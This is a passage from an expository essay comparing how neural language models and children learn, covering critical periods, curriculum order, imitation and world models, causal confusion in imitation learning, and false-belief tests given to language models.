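In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested this by varying when models began training on a second language. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on 600 million tokens of English and 600 million of either German or Finnish. Some models trained on both languages from the start, in alternating batches, like a child in a bilingual home. Others made six passes through the first language and then six through the second, like an emigrant who never hears her first language again.

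The late learners' English was at least as good as the early bilinguals', and often slightly better, which is the reverse of the human pattern. The late learners also forgot almost all of their first language. Extending the training to 48 passes per language did not prevent this forgetting.

A toy example shows why networks forget like this. The English word "gift" means a present, while the German word "Gift" means poison. Suppose a network must output 1 if the word means something nice and −1 if it doesn't. It has one weight, w, for the word and another, g, that is added only when the text is German. Its output is w in English and w + g in German, so w = 1 and g = −2 would get both right.

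Training the network on English first raises w from 0 to 1. If it then trains only on German, its German answer has to fall from 1 to −1. Gradient descent lowers both weights equally, so the network ends with w = 0 and g = −1. It now answers correctly in German, but its English answer has dropped from 1 to 0. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. If the two languages alternate, each round of English pushes w back up and each round of German pushes g further down, until the network answers correctly in both.

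To get a human-like pattern, Constantinescu and colleagues had to reduce the models' plasticity by hand. After the first language, they switched to a different loss:

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + λ × R(θ)

θ is all the weights, and L₂ is the ordinary loss on the second language. R is a penalty that grows as weights move away from their values after training on the first language, especially the weights that mattered most for it. λ sets the penalty's strength. In the toy example, a penalty on changing w would make the network lower g instead and keep both answers right. A language model doesn't separate its languages this cleanly, so protecting one harms the other.

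| | People | Ordinary models | Models with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late second language, compared with early | Worse | As good or slightly better | Much worse |
| First language, once exposure ends | Mostly kept | Almost all lost | Partly kept |

Both human effects appeared together. Keeping the model's performance in its first language as good as that of a model trained only on that language raised its loss on the second language by roughly 1.5. This means the probability it gave the right token was, on a geometric average, about 22% of what it would otherwise have been (e^−1.5 ≈ 0.22).

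The experiment counts strongly against the claim that successful statistical learning alone produces critical periods, since these models learned well and showed no critical period. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that the older networks became resistant to new learning because they were so small. The result supports the innate view only weakly. It shows that a sudden loss of plasticity is enough to produce the pattern, but the human brain might lose plasticity gradually, or partly because of experience. The team also chose λ so that a model would finish equally good at both languages, so the size of the effect doesn't predict its size in people.

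*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* listed critical periods among the parallels between models and children, but the direct test with a second language found the opposite. When the team varied the first language, models that began with Java, a programming language, later did better on English grammar than models that began with most of the natural languages. This result has no obvious parallel in how children learn language.

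These experiments show that language models' learning responds to timing differently from human learning, so a theory of how early years shape a person's later abilities does not carry over to language models. The experiments do not show that language models lack internal models.

### Blocked and mixed practice

Experiments can also keep the training examples the same and change how they are grouped. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, had people learn by trial and error to sort pictures of trees by two rules, one about how leafy a tree was and one about how branchy. On a later test that mixed the rules, people who had practised each rule in a long block did better than people who had practised them mixed. Neural networks did not seem to benefit from blocks. The two rules can require different answers for the same tree, such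 as a leafy one with few branches, so a network that practises the second rule alone tends to overwrite what it learned about the first.

Other experiments have found the same contrast. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, participants read 200 short stories and repeatedly predicted what would happen next. Some stories began in the Jungle Brew House and others in the Deep Ocean Cafe. The location determined how events tended to unfold, but nobody told the participants this. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) reports that people did much better on this kind of prediction task after blocked training, while a standard neural network did much better after mixed training.

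People don't always learn better in blocks, however. Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, found that when two tasks were mixed, people performed worse if the tasks had similar structures than if their structures differed. In one study of how people learn categories, blocks helped when a simple rule defined the categories (d = 0.47), but mixing helped when no simple rule did (d = 0.33), where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the better group would have beaten about 68% of the other group in the first case and 63% in the second.

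In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) reproduced both human patterns in a single network. Their explanation depends on the distinction between in-weight and in-context learning. In-weight learning is the usual kind, in which gradient descent changes the weights. In-context learning leaves the weights fixed, and the network picks up a pattern from examples in its current input. For example, a language model given "strawberry: red, banana: yellow, plum:" will probably continue with "purple".

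They adapted the category study for a transformer, the design that most language models use. The 64 items were lines, each with one of eight lengths and one of eight orientations. Under the simple rule, short lines belonged to category A and long ones to B. Under the other rule, the category depended on both length and orientation. They trained the network on 32 items, presented either one category at a time or mixed, and tested it on the other 32.

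A network that started from random weights could learn only by changing those weights. It did better with mixed items in both versions of the task, because with blocks it forgot category A while training on category B. The team then trained a new network on many different category tasks, all with simple rules and all in blocks. This network could work out a new simple rule from the examples in its input, and did so better when the examples came in blocks. It could not work out the more complicated categories this way.

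The last step was to let this network learn in both ways at once. Gradient descent changes the weights roughly in proportion to the error, which is 1 − p if the network gives the right answer a probability of p. If the network has already inferred the rule from context and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the error is 0.01, and the weights change too little to cause forgetting. If it can't find a rule and gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, the error is fifty times larger, so the weights change a lot and training in blocks causes forgetting. The network therefore does better with blocks when there is a simple rule and better with mixing when there is not, as people do.

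Russin and colleagues repeated this with a task in which colours and animals determined positions on a five-by-five grid. For example, blue might mean the third column and alligator the second row. In the original study, people saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to place the other 16. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people (81%) managed this, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) after mixed practice. The network that had learned to learn from context also placed new combinations correctly and did better with blocks. Two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, showed the same advantage without being trained for the task.

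This is one of the best results for defenders of the analogy, because the same change has the same effect on people and on the network, in two opposite directions, and the theory explains why. The network also has to place a blue alligator it has never seen, which is a bit like finding a way around a closed bridge, since it can't have memorised the answer.

However, the small network preferred blocks because the researchers had trained it on blocks. *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges this. It does not settle whether people prefer blocks because of how the brain is built, for example its limited working memory, or because of their experience. It is also unclear why the language models prefer blocks, though the researchers suspect that human writing tends to put related examples next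 to each other.

Other networks have reproduced the human advantage from blocked training by different means. The network in *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* keeps separate representations for separate contexts. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* adds a mechanism that learns which units to use for which task. So we cannot tell from the match which of these mechanisms, if any, people use.

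There is also an uncomfortable detail in the BabyLM results. Charpentier and colleagues could not test their models by putting examples in the input, because models with so little training data do not learn from context reliably. They cite a finding that the attention heads needed for it develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while the third round allowed a total exposure of at most a billion words. A language model with a child's allowance of text may therefore lack the very kind of learning that makes larger models resemble people here. (Russin's small networks got around this with tasks designed for the purpose.)

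### Words from one child's video

Developers can also change where the data come from. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. If he was awake twelve hours a day, the recordings cover less than 1% of his waking hours in that period.

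The network has one part for images and another for text, and both turn their input into positions in the same mathematical space. Vong's supplementary material describes a contrastive training method. When the child sees a ball and hears "look at the ball", training moves the picture and the words closer together and moves the picture away from things people said at other moments. Over many such pairs, the word "ball" ends up near pictures of balls, because the scenes paired with the word have balls in common.

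The network learned to match many everyday words to the right objects and could apply some of them to pictures of objects it had not seen before. But it struggled to name objects in unfamiliar scenes, as Anna Mao notes in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics.

The study is strong evidence about what can be learned from the input. Some psychologists have argued that children need built-in assumptions to learn their first words, such as that a new word names a whole object. A fairly generic learner learned many of the words in this child's life without such assumptions. Vong and colleagues are careful to say that these aspects of meaning are "learnable" from one child's input.

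The same video can be enough for both a network and a child to learn from, even if they use it in quite different ways. A child can follow her mother's gaze, reach for a ball, or work out from a frown that she has picked up the wrong thing. The network was trained on still frames and transcripts in which someone had already divided the speech into words. The child who wore the camera had also helped select the network's training data, because the camera pointed wherever he turned his head.

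Showing that a network can learn words from the input does not show that children use that input in the same way. To test this, researchers could remove part of the input and compare the effects. For example, if the network learns "ball" only from frames in which the ball is large and central, they could check whether children also fail to learn words for things that they mostly see at the edge of a scene.

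Later work suggests that networks don't learn language especially well from child-like input. Huebner and colleagues had found that models could learn more from speech addressed to children than from the same amount of text written for adults. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) compared such speech with Wikipedia text in English, French and German, using two training objectives and three tests of grammar, and found that the benefit was inconsistent. Such speech may still help children by holding their attention, which a network doesn't need.

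Adding pictures has not helped much either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry combining images with text beat the organisers' baselines. The third round had a single entry in that track, which scored 26.7 on the visual tasks against 49.7 for the better baseline. The organisers think the track's rules may be partly to blame, since participants had to work with precomputed numerical descriptions of the images.

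### What the changes do inside the network

Almost all of these experiments measure success by test scores, but networks with quite different hidden layers can get the same score. A curriculum that raises a score may have given the network a better internal model or led it to memorize more individual cases.

In the third BabyLM round, for example, models made no progress on the past tenses of invented verbs for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to improve. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may have moved from memorising, or from applying a pattern too widely, to real generalisation. They may be right, but the models could also have produced the same scores by slowly accumulating similar-sounding verbs.

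*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* comes closer to examining what happens inside a model. It follows fairly small language models through training on the same data in different orders, and uses diagnostics to infer which phase of learning each model is in. The models went through the same phases whatever the order, and the curricula mainly changed which data they saw in each phase. The direction of the ordering still mattered, and the paper proposes that a curriculum may help by keeping the late part of training stable. This benefit is very different from the one a teacher expects from teaching counting before addition. The phases describe the course of training and do not show whether anything in the network represents a quantity or a street.

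Some smaller studies have measured representations directly. Russin and colleagues mention one in which grouping related trials into blocks encouraged abstract, rule-like representations to form in a network's activity, though that network was built to resemble the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning and control. Flesch's team first let a network learn how the pictures of trees varied, without any rules, so that it arranged the trees somewhat as people do. The network then forgot less when it practised the rules in blocks, so its existing internal arrangement altered the effect of the training.

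Russin and colleagues also trained their own network on the colours and animals while randomly blocking its attention to the examples in its input, as a rough equivalent of overloading a person's working memory. The more they blocked, the worse the network became at placing new combinations and the more slowly it learned. But it made more errors, so its weights changed more, and it later remembered the examples better when they were no longer in the input. People who learn under a heavier memory load also learn more slowly and remember better afterwards.

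This shows that the network uses its attention to the examples, which comparing scores could not have shown. It does not show whether the network represents the grid, with blue as a column and alligator as a row, or reaches the right square in some other way. Researchers could test this by training copies on blocked and mixed examples, looking for the row and the column in each copy's activity, and then changing the column while leaving the row alone. If only the copy trained on blocked examples then put the blue alligator where a red one belongs, that would be evidence that the blocked curriculum had produced an internal model. Researchers could also suppress the structure throughout training to see which abilities fail to develop.

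## Whether learning by imitation produces an internal model

A language model learns mostly by imitating what people wrote. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the reinforcement learning pioneer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this kind of learning produces a world model. Sutton denied it, and the two also disagreed about whether children learn by imitation at all.

### Sutton and Patel

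Patel thought that a system could not reproduce the trillions of words on the internet without building a world model. He also said that children start by imitating, first trying to copy the shape of their mother's mouth, then repeating words they don't understand, and later copying skills such as hunting.

Sutton replied that language models copy people, who have a model of the world, and that copying them is different from having one. He defines a world model as beliefs about what will happen if you do something, which you learn by doing things and seeing what happens. It can cover physics and how to travel from California to Edmonton. He thinks a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that it will not change if something unexpected happens.

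Sutton saw babies waving their hands and moving their eyes without anyone showing them how. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out every step of Arctic seal hunting alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to trial and error and learning by prediction.

How children learn does not settle whether a machine that learns by imitation forms a world model. Patel may be right that children imitate from the start, but they also reach for things, drop them and taste them, and their models of the world may come from those actions. A network that only imitates might then form no such model. If Sutton is right that children don't imitate from the start, a machine might still get a world model in a way that no child does, as Kelvin's tide predictor did. Some researchers answer the two questions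 differently. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) considers language models as models of how adults understand language, but denies that children learn language the way these models do.

Sutton's point about unexpected events concerns learning. Suppose the guide with the map in her head could no longer form lasting memories. If a visitor told her that the bridge was closed, she would work out the detour by the mill, but the next morning she would send people to the bridge again. She would have a map but be unable to update it. A language model whose weights no longer change may be in a similar position. Patel pointed out that these models do adjust within a conversation, for example by abandoning an approach to a maths problem halfway through and starting again.

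Sutton's argument about the goal of training is stronger. In thrillers, cars that go over cliffs usually explode, while real cars seldom do. A network trained on thrillers would learn to predict an explosion. If developers added accident reports, the network would have to predict different endings for the two kinds of text. A model of real cars might help with that, but so might a record of what each kind of writer tends to say.

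In October 2025, Patel published a reply on his site, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He granted that people do not learn from their culture by predicting the next token, and suggested that supervised learning might be to human cultural learning what planes are to birds. But he argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are not different in kind, because predicting a word is like a one-token round of reinforcement learning.

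The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose the network picks a token at random according to its own probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if it picks the one that the person wrote and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gave that token, and for any weight w

∂p/∂w = p × ∂(ln p)/∂w

Raising the expected reward therefore moves every weight in the same direction as lowering the loss, −ln p, and only the size of the step differs. If the network gave "glass" a probability of 0.20, lowering the loss moves the weights five times as far as raising the expected reward. However, an action in reinforcement learning usually affects what comes next. If a language model in training picks "bath" instead of "glass", the next word of the text is still the one the author wrote.

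Patel also thought that whether to call the result a world model or just a model of people was "a semantic debate". He wrote that refusing to call it a world model defines the term by the process we think is necessary to build one. This is a good objection to Sutton, because whether a system has a world model doesn't depend on how it acquired the model. But Patel's own evidence, that language models teach him biology and history flexibly and coherently, is about their behaviour. Neither man looked for the internal model itself, as researchers have tried to do in networks trained on board games, or relied on a theorem that capable agents must contain world models.

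He also pointed out that developers now train language models by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation, using tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and working code. If one of these models has a world model, imitation may not be the only cause.

### Newborns, apes and puzzle boxes

Sutton asked Patel what children imitate in their first six months. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s, when Meltzoff and Moore reported that newborns copy faces. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* (2014) describes one of their experiments, with babies 12 to 17 days old. An adult showed each baby a blank face for 90 seconds, then made one of three gestures (sticking out the tongue, opening the mouth or pushing out the lips) four times within 15 seconds, and waited 20 seconds for a response. Six students watched the video without knowing which gesture the baby had seen,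 and ranked the gestures by how likely the baby was to be imitating each one.

Later studies gave mixed results. *Testing the arousal hypothesis of neonatal imitation in infant rhesus macaques* (2017) cites a meta-analysis in which babies matched tongue protrusion most consistently, and some researchers say it is the only gesture they match. A baby might stick out her tongue simply because an interesting face excites her. But in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (2019), Nagy, Pilling and colleagues examined 42 babies no more than three days old, frame by frame, and reported that they imitated a head movement and finger gestures as well as tongue protrusion. Researchers also disagree about how a baby could match a face she sees to a movement she can only feel, according to *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* (2022).

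Even if newborns do imitate, these experiments don't show that they learn anything by it, because a baby who copies someone sticking out their tongue could already stick out her own.

Sutton also said that animals have no basic learning process called imitation, which seems too strong. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* (2018) reports that apes can learn to copy movements on request and then copy new ones, though less faithfully than children do. One young chimpanzee with no hammer or nut made the motions of cracking a nut while watching another chimpanzee do it.

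By their second year, children imitate selectively. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (2016) describes an experiment by Gergely and colleagues in which 14-month-olds watched an adult bend down and switch on a light panel with her forehead. If her hands were resting on the table, the infants used their foreheads too. If she had pretended to be cold and wrapped herself in a cloth that covered her hands, they used their hands, perhaps understanding that she had used her head only because her hands were busy. Children of 18 months will also complete an action they have seen an adult try and fail to do, but *The direct perception hypothesis* (2014) notes a controversy over how much this copying depends on understanding the other person's goal.

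Older children can be less selective. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) had young chimpanzees and children aged three to four watch a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Some steps were useless, such as tapping the top of the box, but the chimpanzees and children could see which steps mattered only when the box was clear rather than opaque. With the clear box, the chimpanzees were able to leave out the useless steps, according to a later summary by Horner and Whiten (2007). The children still copied them, according to *What makes young kids different from young chimps?* (2006), a blog post about the study.

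Psychologists call this over-imitation, and it does not necessarily mean that the children understood less than the chimpanzees. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) found over-imitation in both adults and children, who did not know they were in an experiment. Their box was also transparent, and the useless steps included striking a false ceiling inside it with a probe. An adult can presumably see that this achieves nothing, but may copy it anyway because it seems to be how people open the box.

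A child who copies an action may or may not understand what it does, and even a child who understands it may copy the pointless parts. This weakens the first premise of the imitation version of the developmental argument. What a child does beyond copying, like the four-year-old's fifth plate, is better evidence of understanding.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, examined whether language models can innovate or only imitate. They distinguished imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. They expected language models to be good at imitation and worse at innovation, and proposed thinking of them as a cultural technology, like print or libraries, that gives people access to what others have written.

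In the researchers' main task, someone needs to draw a circle without a compass, and the choices are a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, and a stove. A ruler is often kept with a compass, but only the teapot would work. As a control, they also asked which object goes best with a compass, expecting the answer to be the ruler. They tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. Each model answered every question six times, once for each order of the three options, because the order could change its answer.

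| | Chose the associated object (ruler) when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object (teapot) when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Someone choosing at random would pick the teapot a third of the time. text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, picked the useful object only 9% of the time, so the association with the usual tool seems to have made it do worse than chance. GPT-4 did clearly worse than the adults, but its 9-point difference from the children could be chance, because it is less than twice the standard error of the difference (about 5 points by my calculation).

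All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The results were already changing in 2023. The May preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation*, did not include GPT-4 and called the models "much less capable" than children and adults at this task. The version published in October included GPT-4 and called the models only "less capable".

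The second task used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are placed on it. Some versions need only one block and others need a combination, and part of the problem is to find out which. Because both the machine and the word "blicket" are made up, the problem can't be solved from common knowledge. Four-year-olds who played freely with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models did not arrive at the right general principle.

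That result seems to support Sutton, but two reinforcement learning algorithms tested in the same research also did poorly compared with children, even though the researchers had trained them in advance on every kind of machine. Learning from experience was apparently not enough either, at least with those algorithms. The test is harder to repeat on later language models because some of them cited the team's earlier articles on blicket detectors as the source of their answers.

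Yiu and colleagues reasonably infer that if a system trained only on text can do something, then text is enough to learn it from. A failure is weaker evidence that text is not enough. gpt-3.5-turbo chose the useful object more than six times as often as text-davinci-003, though neither model had handled objects. So text-davinci-003's choice of the ruler did not show that finding new uses for objects requires handling them.

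### The brake light

Work on self-driving cars shows how a good imitator can miss the causes of what it imitates. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two networks learn to drive by copying a human driver's actions. Both get pictures of the road, but one also gets the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network drives worse, because it learns to brake when the light is on.

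Here is a version with invented numbers. A recording contains 1,000 frames, in which the driver stops for ten pedestrians and brakes for ten frames each time. The light comes on one frame after the braking starts and goes off one frame after it ends. Compare two rules that the network could learn:

- **Brake when the light is on.** This is wrong in the first frame of each stop and in the first frame after it. It makes 20 mistakes and is right 98% of the time.
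- **Brake when there is a pedestrian in the road.** This is what the driver does, but pedestrians are hard to recognise, and the network misjudges 3% of the frames. It is right 97% of the time.

Training favours a rule of braking when the light is on. When the network takes over the car, the light is off, so the network does not brake. The light therefore stays off, and the car hits all ten pedestrians. Testing the network on new recordings of the human driver would not have revealed the problem, because the rule would have been right 98% of the time on those too.

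The mistake is to confuse two probabilities. In the recording the light is on in 100 frames, and the driver is braking in 90 of them:

P(brake | light on) = 90/100 = 0.9

Now suppose a passenger switches the light on by hand at random moments. The driver takes no notice and goes on braking in a tenth of all frames:

P(brake | do(light on)) = 100/1,000 = 0.1

The "do" means somebody set the light from outside instead of just observing it. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a network can get the "do" probabilities right only if it has learned which things affect the driver. More recent work, such as *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

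The problem also occurs when no one has planted a misleading light. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One version received the car's recent path as well as the current view.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
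| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The version with more information predicted the recordings better but did worse on all three measures of driving, although the collision figures vary a lot between runs. A car's recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and this helps predict the driver's next action because drivers mostly continue what they were doing.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network with random parts of its input blanked out, so that it learns a separate way of driving for every combination of inputs. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs, so our example has four: the light, the pedestrians, both or neither. The recordings aren't enough to determine which combination is right, so the system tests how well each way of driving works, or asks the expert what to do in situations where they would lead to different actions. Both methods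 need something beyond the original recordings, which is roughly what Sutton would have predicted.

A language model can have a similar problem when it writes, because it continues from its own earlier words, while in training it always continued text written by people.

### Copying somebody who experiments

Different recordings would also have helped. Suppose we add 1,000 frames from a second car, where the driver brakes just as often but the bulb in the brake light is broken. The rule about the light is wrong in the 100 new frames in which the driver brakes, so over both cars it is right in 1,880 frames out of 2,000, or 94%. The rule about pedestrians is still right 97% of the time, so training now favours it, although the network still only imitates the driver.

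In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert who performs experiments. The expert acts in a small artificial world with five quantities, A to E, some of which affect others. These connections change every round. The expert first sets each quantity in turn to see what happens to the rest, then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best action. The network learned only to predict the expert's actions.

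In all the training rounds, D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly. The network then acted for itself in rounds where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It performed the experiments, found the connection and used it, earning a reward close to the best possible. As with the closed bridge, the expert had never taken this route in training. The network's choices also matched the expert's better than they matched several simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations alone.

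A second experiment used ten quantities and a cue that showed which five were relevant. The network learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations it had never seen the expert test.

This result is a good answer to the claim that a system trained by imitation can only repeat what it has seen. It also counts against Sutton's view that such a system makes no changes when something unexpected happens, because the network chose its final action based on how its experiments turned out, while its weights stayed fixed. A system can apparently learn how to experiment by imitation, but it still has to run the experiments itself, since observation alone was not enough when the researchers prevented the network from acting during the test.

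Lampinen and colleagues argue that the internet is full of text describing what people tried, what happened and why, such as scientific papers and accounts of debugging. They tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text, on a game in which the player must work out which of three features (colour, shape or texture) determines the correct object. The prompt contained four worked examples, and one of the features never determined the correct object in them. The model could then solve a new game in which that feature did, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

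Explanations helped smaller networks too. In one version, the correct object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not indicate which feature mattered. Networks that had also learned to predict explanations about one feature, either shape or texture, later chose objects by that feature. In the driving example, a passenger who says "he's braking for that woman" might help the learner as much as a broken bulb would.

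The researchers acknowledge that their worlds contain only a handful of quantities and no feedback loops, and they expect systems that also learn by acting to be more reliable. They tested the network's behaviour but did not look inside it for a representation of the connections. Still, success in the rounds where D affects E would be fairly surprising if the network had no internal model of that round's connections, so it is much better evidence of such a model than a low error on the expert's recorded actions would be.

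### "I'm hungry"

Imitation might also give a network a good model of other people without connecting their words to anything in the network itself. For example, a household robot's network could learn from video of a family by predicting what they will do and say next. After a few months, it might predict very well when the daughter will say "I'm hungry", which she tends to do at about half past five, when she smells onions frying, or if she left her lunch at school. To predict this, the network may well have formed an internal model of hunger, with a quantity that rises in the hours after a meal and falls when the girl eats.

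The girl says "I'm hungry" because she is hungry, and a child who had never heard anyone say so would still want to eat. The network, however, produces those words because somebody in the room would probably say them next.

We could try to give the robot a hunger of its own by feeding its battery's charge into the network as an extra input, but this would not change what it says. The charge does not help predict when the girl will ask for dinner, so gradient descent would not train the network to use it. Any weight that connects the two by accident would tend to shrink towards zero or stay at a harmless value. The robot would still predict "I'm hungry" at half past five even with a full battery, and running low on power would not make it mention food.

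A defender of imitation can reply that this is a fact about the family's conversation. If the parents often said "the robot needs charging" when its battery was low, the charge would help predict their words, and the network would learn to use it. But the network would only have learned when the parents mention the battery. The robot would speak up because its battery is low only if something depended on its speaking, such as a reward for staying charged, just as the girl's dinner sometimes depends on her speaking up.

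## Tests from developmental psychology given to language models

Three-year-olds can't explain what they understand about other people's minds, so psychologists infer it from tests. In the early 1980s, Wimmer and Perner told children about a boy named Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is at the playground, and asked where he would look for it when he came home. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- and four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds.

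Psychologists usually credit a child who passes a false belief task with understanding that people can be mistaken. If a language model also passes, it seems fair to credit the model with the same concept.

### From a score to a concept

Psychologists call what a test is meant to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures that construct. Validity depends on who takes the test. An eye chart tests eyesight well for most people, but someone who has memorised the letters can pass without seeing them, and a four-year-old with perfect sight will fail if he can't read.

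Researchers dispute the validity of the false belief task even for children. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite evidence that children score consistently when retested, and that their scores correlate with real social skills such as detecting lies. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) cites critics who say that the task also requires other abilities and doesn't predict much outside the laboratory.

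A language model may have memorised published tests. Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, gave twelve classic experiments to Google's LaMDA. In pilot runs, LaMDA cited the published studies in its answers, so the team changed the names and objects. When the "blickets" in Gopnik's experiments became "zerpdas", LaMDA confidently identified the zerpda as a bright blue wig.

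Changing the names in a false-belief story doesn't remove every shortcut. In most stories where somebody moves an object behind its owner's back, the owner looks for it in the old place, and a model could learn this pattern without representing anyone's beliefs. A four-year-old has heard far fewer such stories, but she may have other shortcuts, such as pointing to wherever the object is now. Psychologists ask control questions to catch children's shortcuts, but these questions won't necessarily catch a model's.

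Putting an experiment into words can also change what it measures. Infants who watch a puppet show have to work out from the movements which puppet is helping. Kosoy and colleagues described such scenes to LaMDA in text, and it scored 5 out of 5 for preferring the helper, but the description may have spared it the inference that infants have to make. LaMDA did much worse on causal reasoning, averaging 1.34.

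The best-known dispute over these tests began in February 2023, when Michal Kosinski proposed that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in large language models. Tomer Ullman replied the same month that the models failed after trivial changes to the stories. For example, if Maxi's cupboards had glass doors, he would see where the chocolate was. LaMDA scored 3.66 and 3.74 on two standard false belief tasks, but 2.49 on variations based on Ullman's.

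Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, give a similar summary of the research since then. They report that models' answers shift with the standard changes in what a character knows, but less than people's do, and that models often fail when the test is altered slightly. They also object that many studies tested a few closed models, whose training text nobody outside the company can check.

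### Failures that hide an ability

A child may fail a test because she misunderstood the question, forgot part of the story or couldn't resist pointing at some chocolate. Psychologists call such obstacles task demands, and they distinguish her competence (what she is able to do) from her performance (what she does on a given test).

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same problem in language models. One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and ask which is more grammatical. Another, which Evanson and colleagues used with GPT-2, is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method demands less of the model because it does not require understanding an instruction about grammar.

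Hu and Frank compared methods like these on grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning, using 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the smallest models tended to benefit most, though the link with size was statistically clear in only three of the four areas. Some models did little better than guessing when asked directly about grammar, so a researcher who used only that method might have concluded that those models had learned no grammar.

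They also tested ten checkpoints of one model, OLMo 7B, on word prediction and on analogies made of digits. The less demanding tests revealed each ability earlier in training. So when a model appears to acquire an ability depends partly on how researchers test for it, as it does with children. Some psychologists think infants under two can pass a false belief task that doesn't rely on complex language, while others think only tests in language show real understanding.

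Reducing a test's demands doesn't make it more valid in every respect. A model that only has to choose between two words can also succeed through a bias toward one of them, so tests of this kind need careful controls.

### David, Marta and the wine

Rivière and colleagues used a less demanding test with such controls, and gave it to models at many points in their training. It consists of 192 short passages from an earlier study by Trott and others. In one of them, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. The passage breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "garage" and "fridge".

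In another version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out. The last sentence can also be "David goes to get the wine from the", which doesn't mention his beliefs.

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David is out when Marta moves the wine | garage | garage |
| David watches Marta move the wine | fridge | fridge |

The passages also vary in which place they mention first and which they mention last, so a model that always picks the place mentioned last gets only half of them right. Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions, because each of these four features has two options.

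The measure is the log-odds of the two places:

log-odds = log₂(P(garage) / P(fridge))

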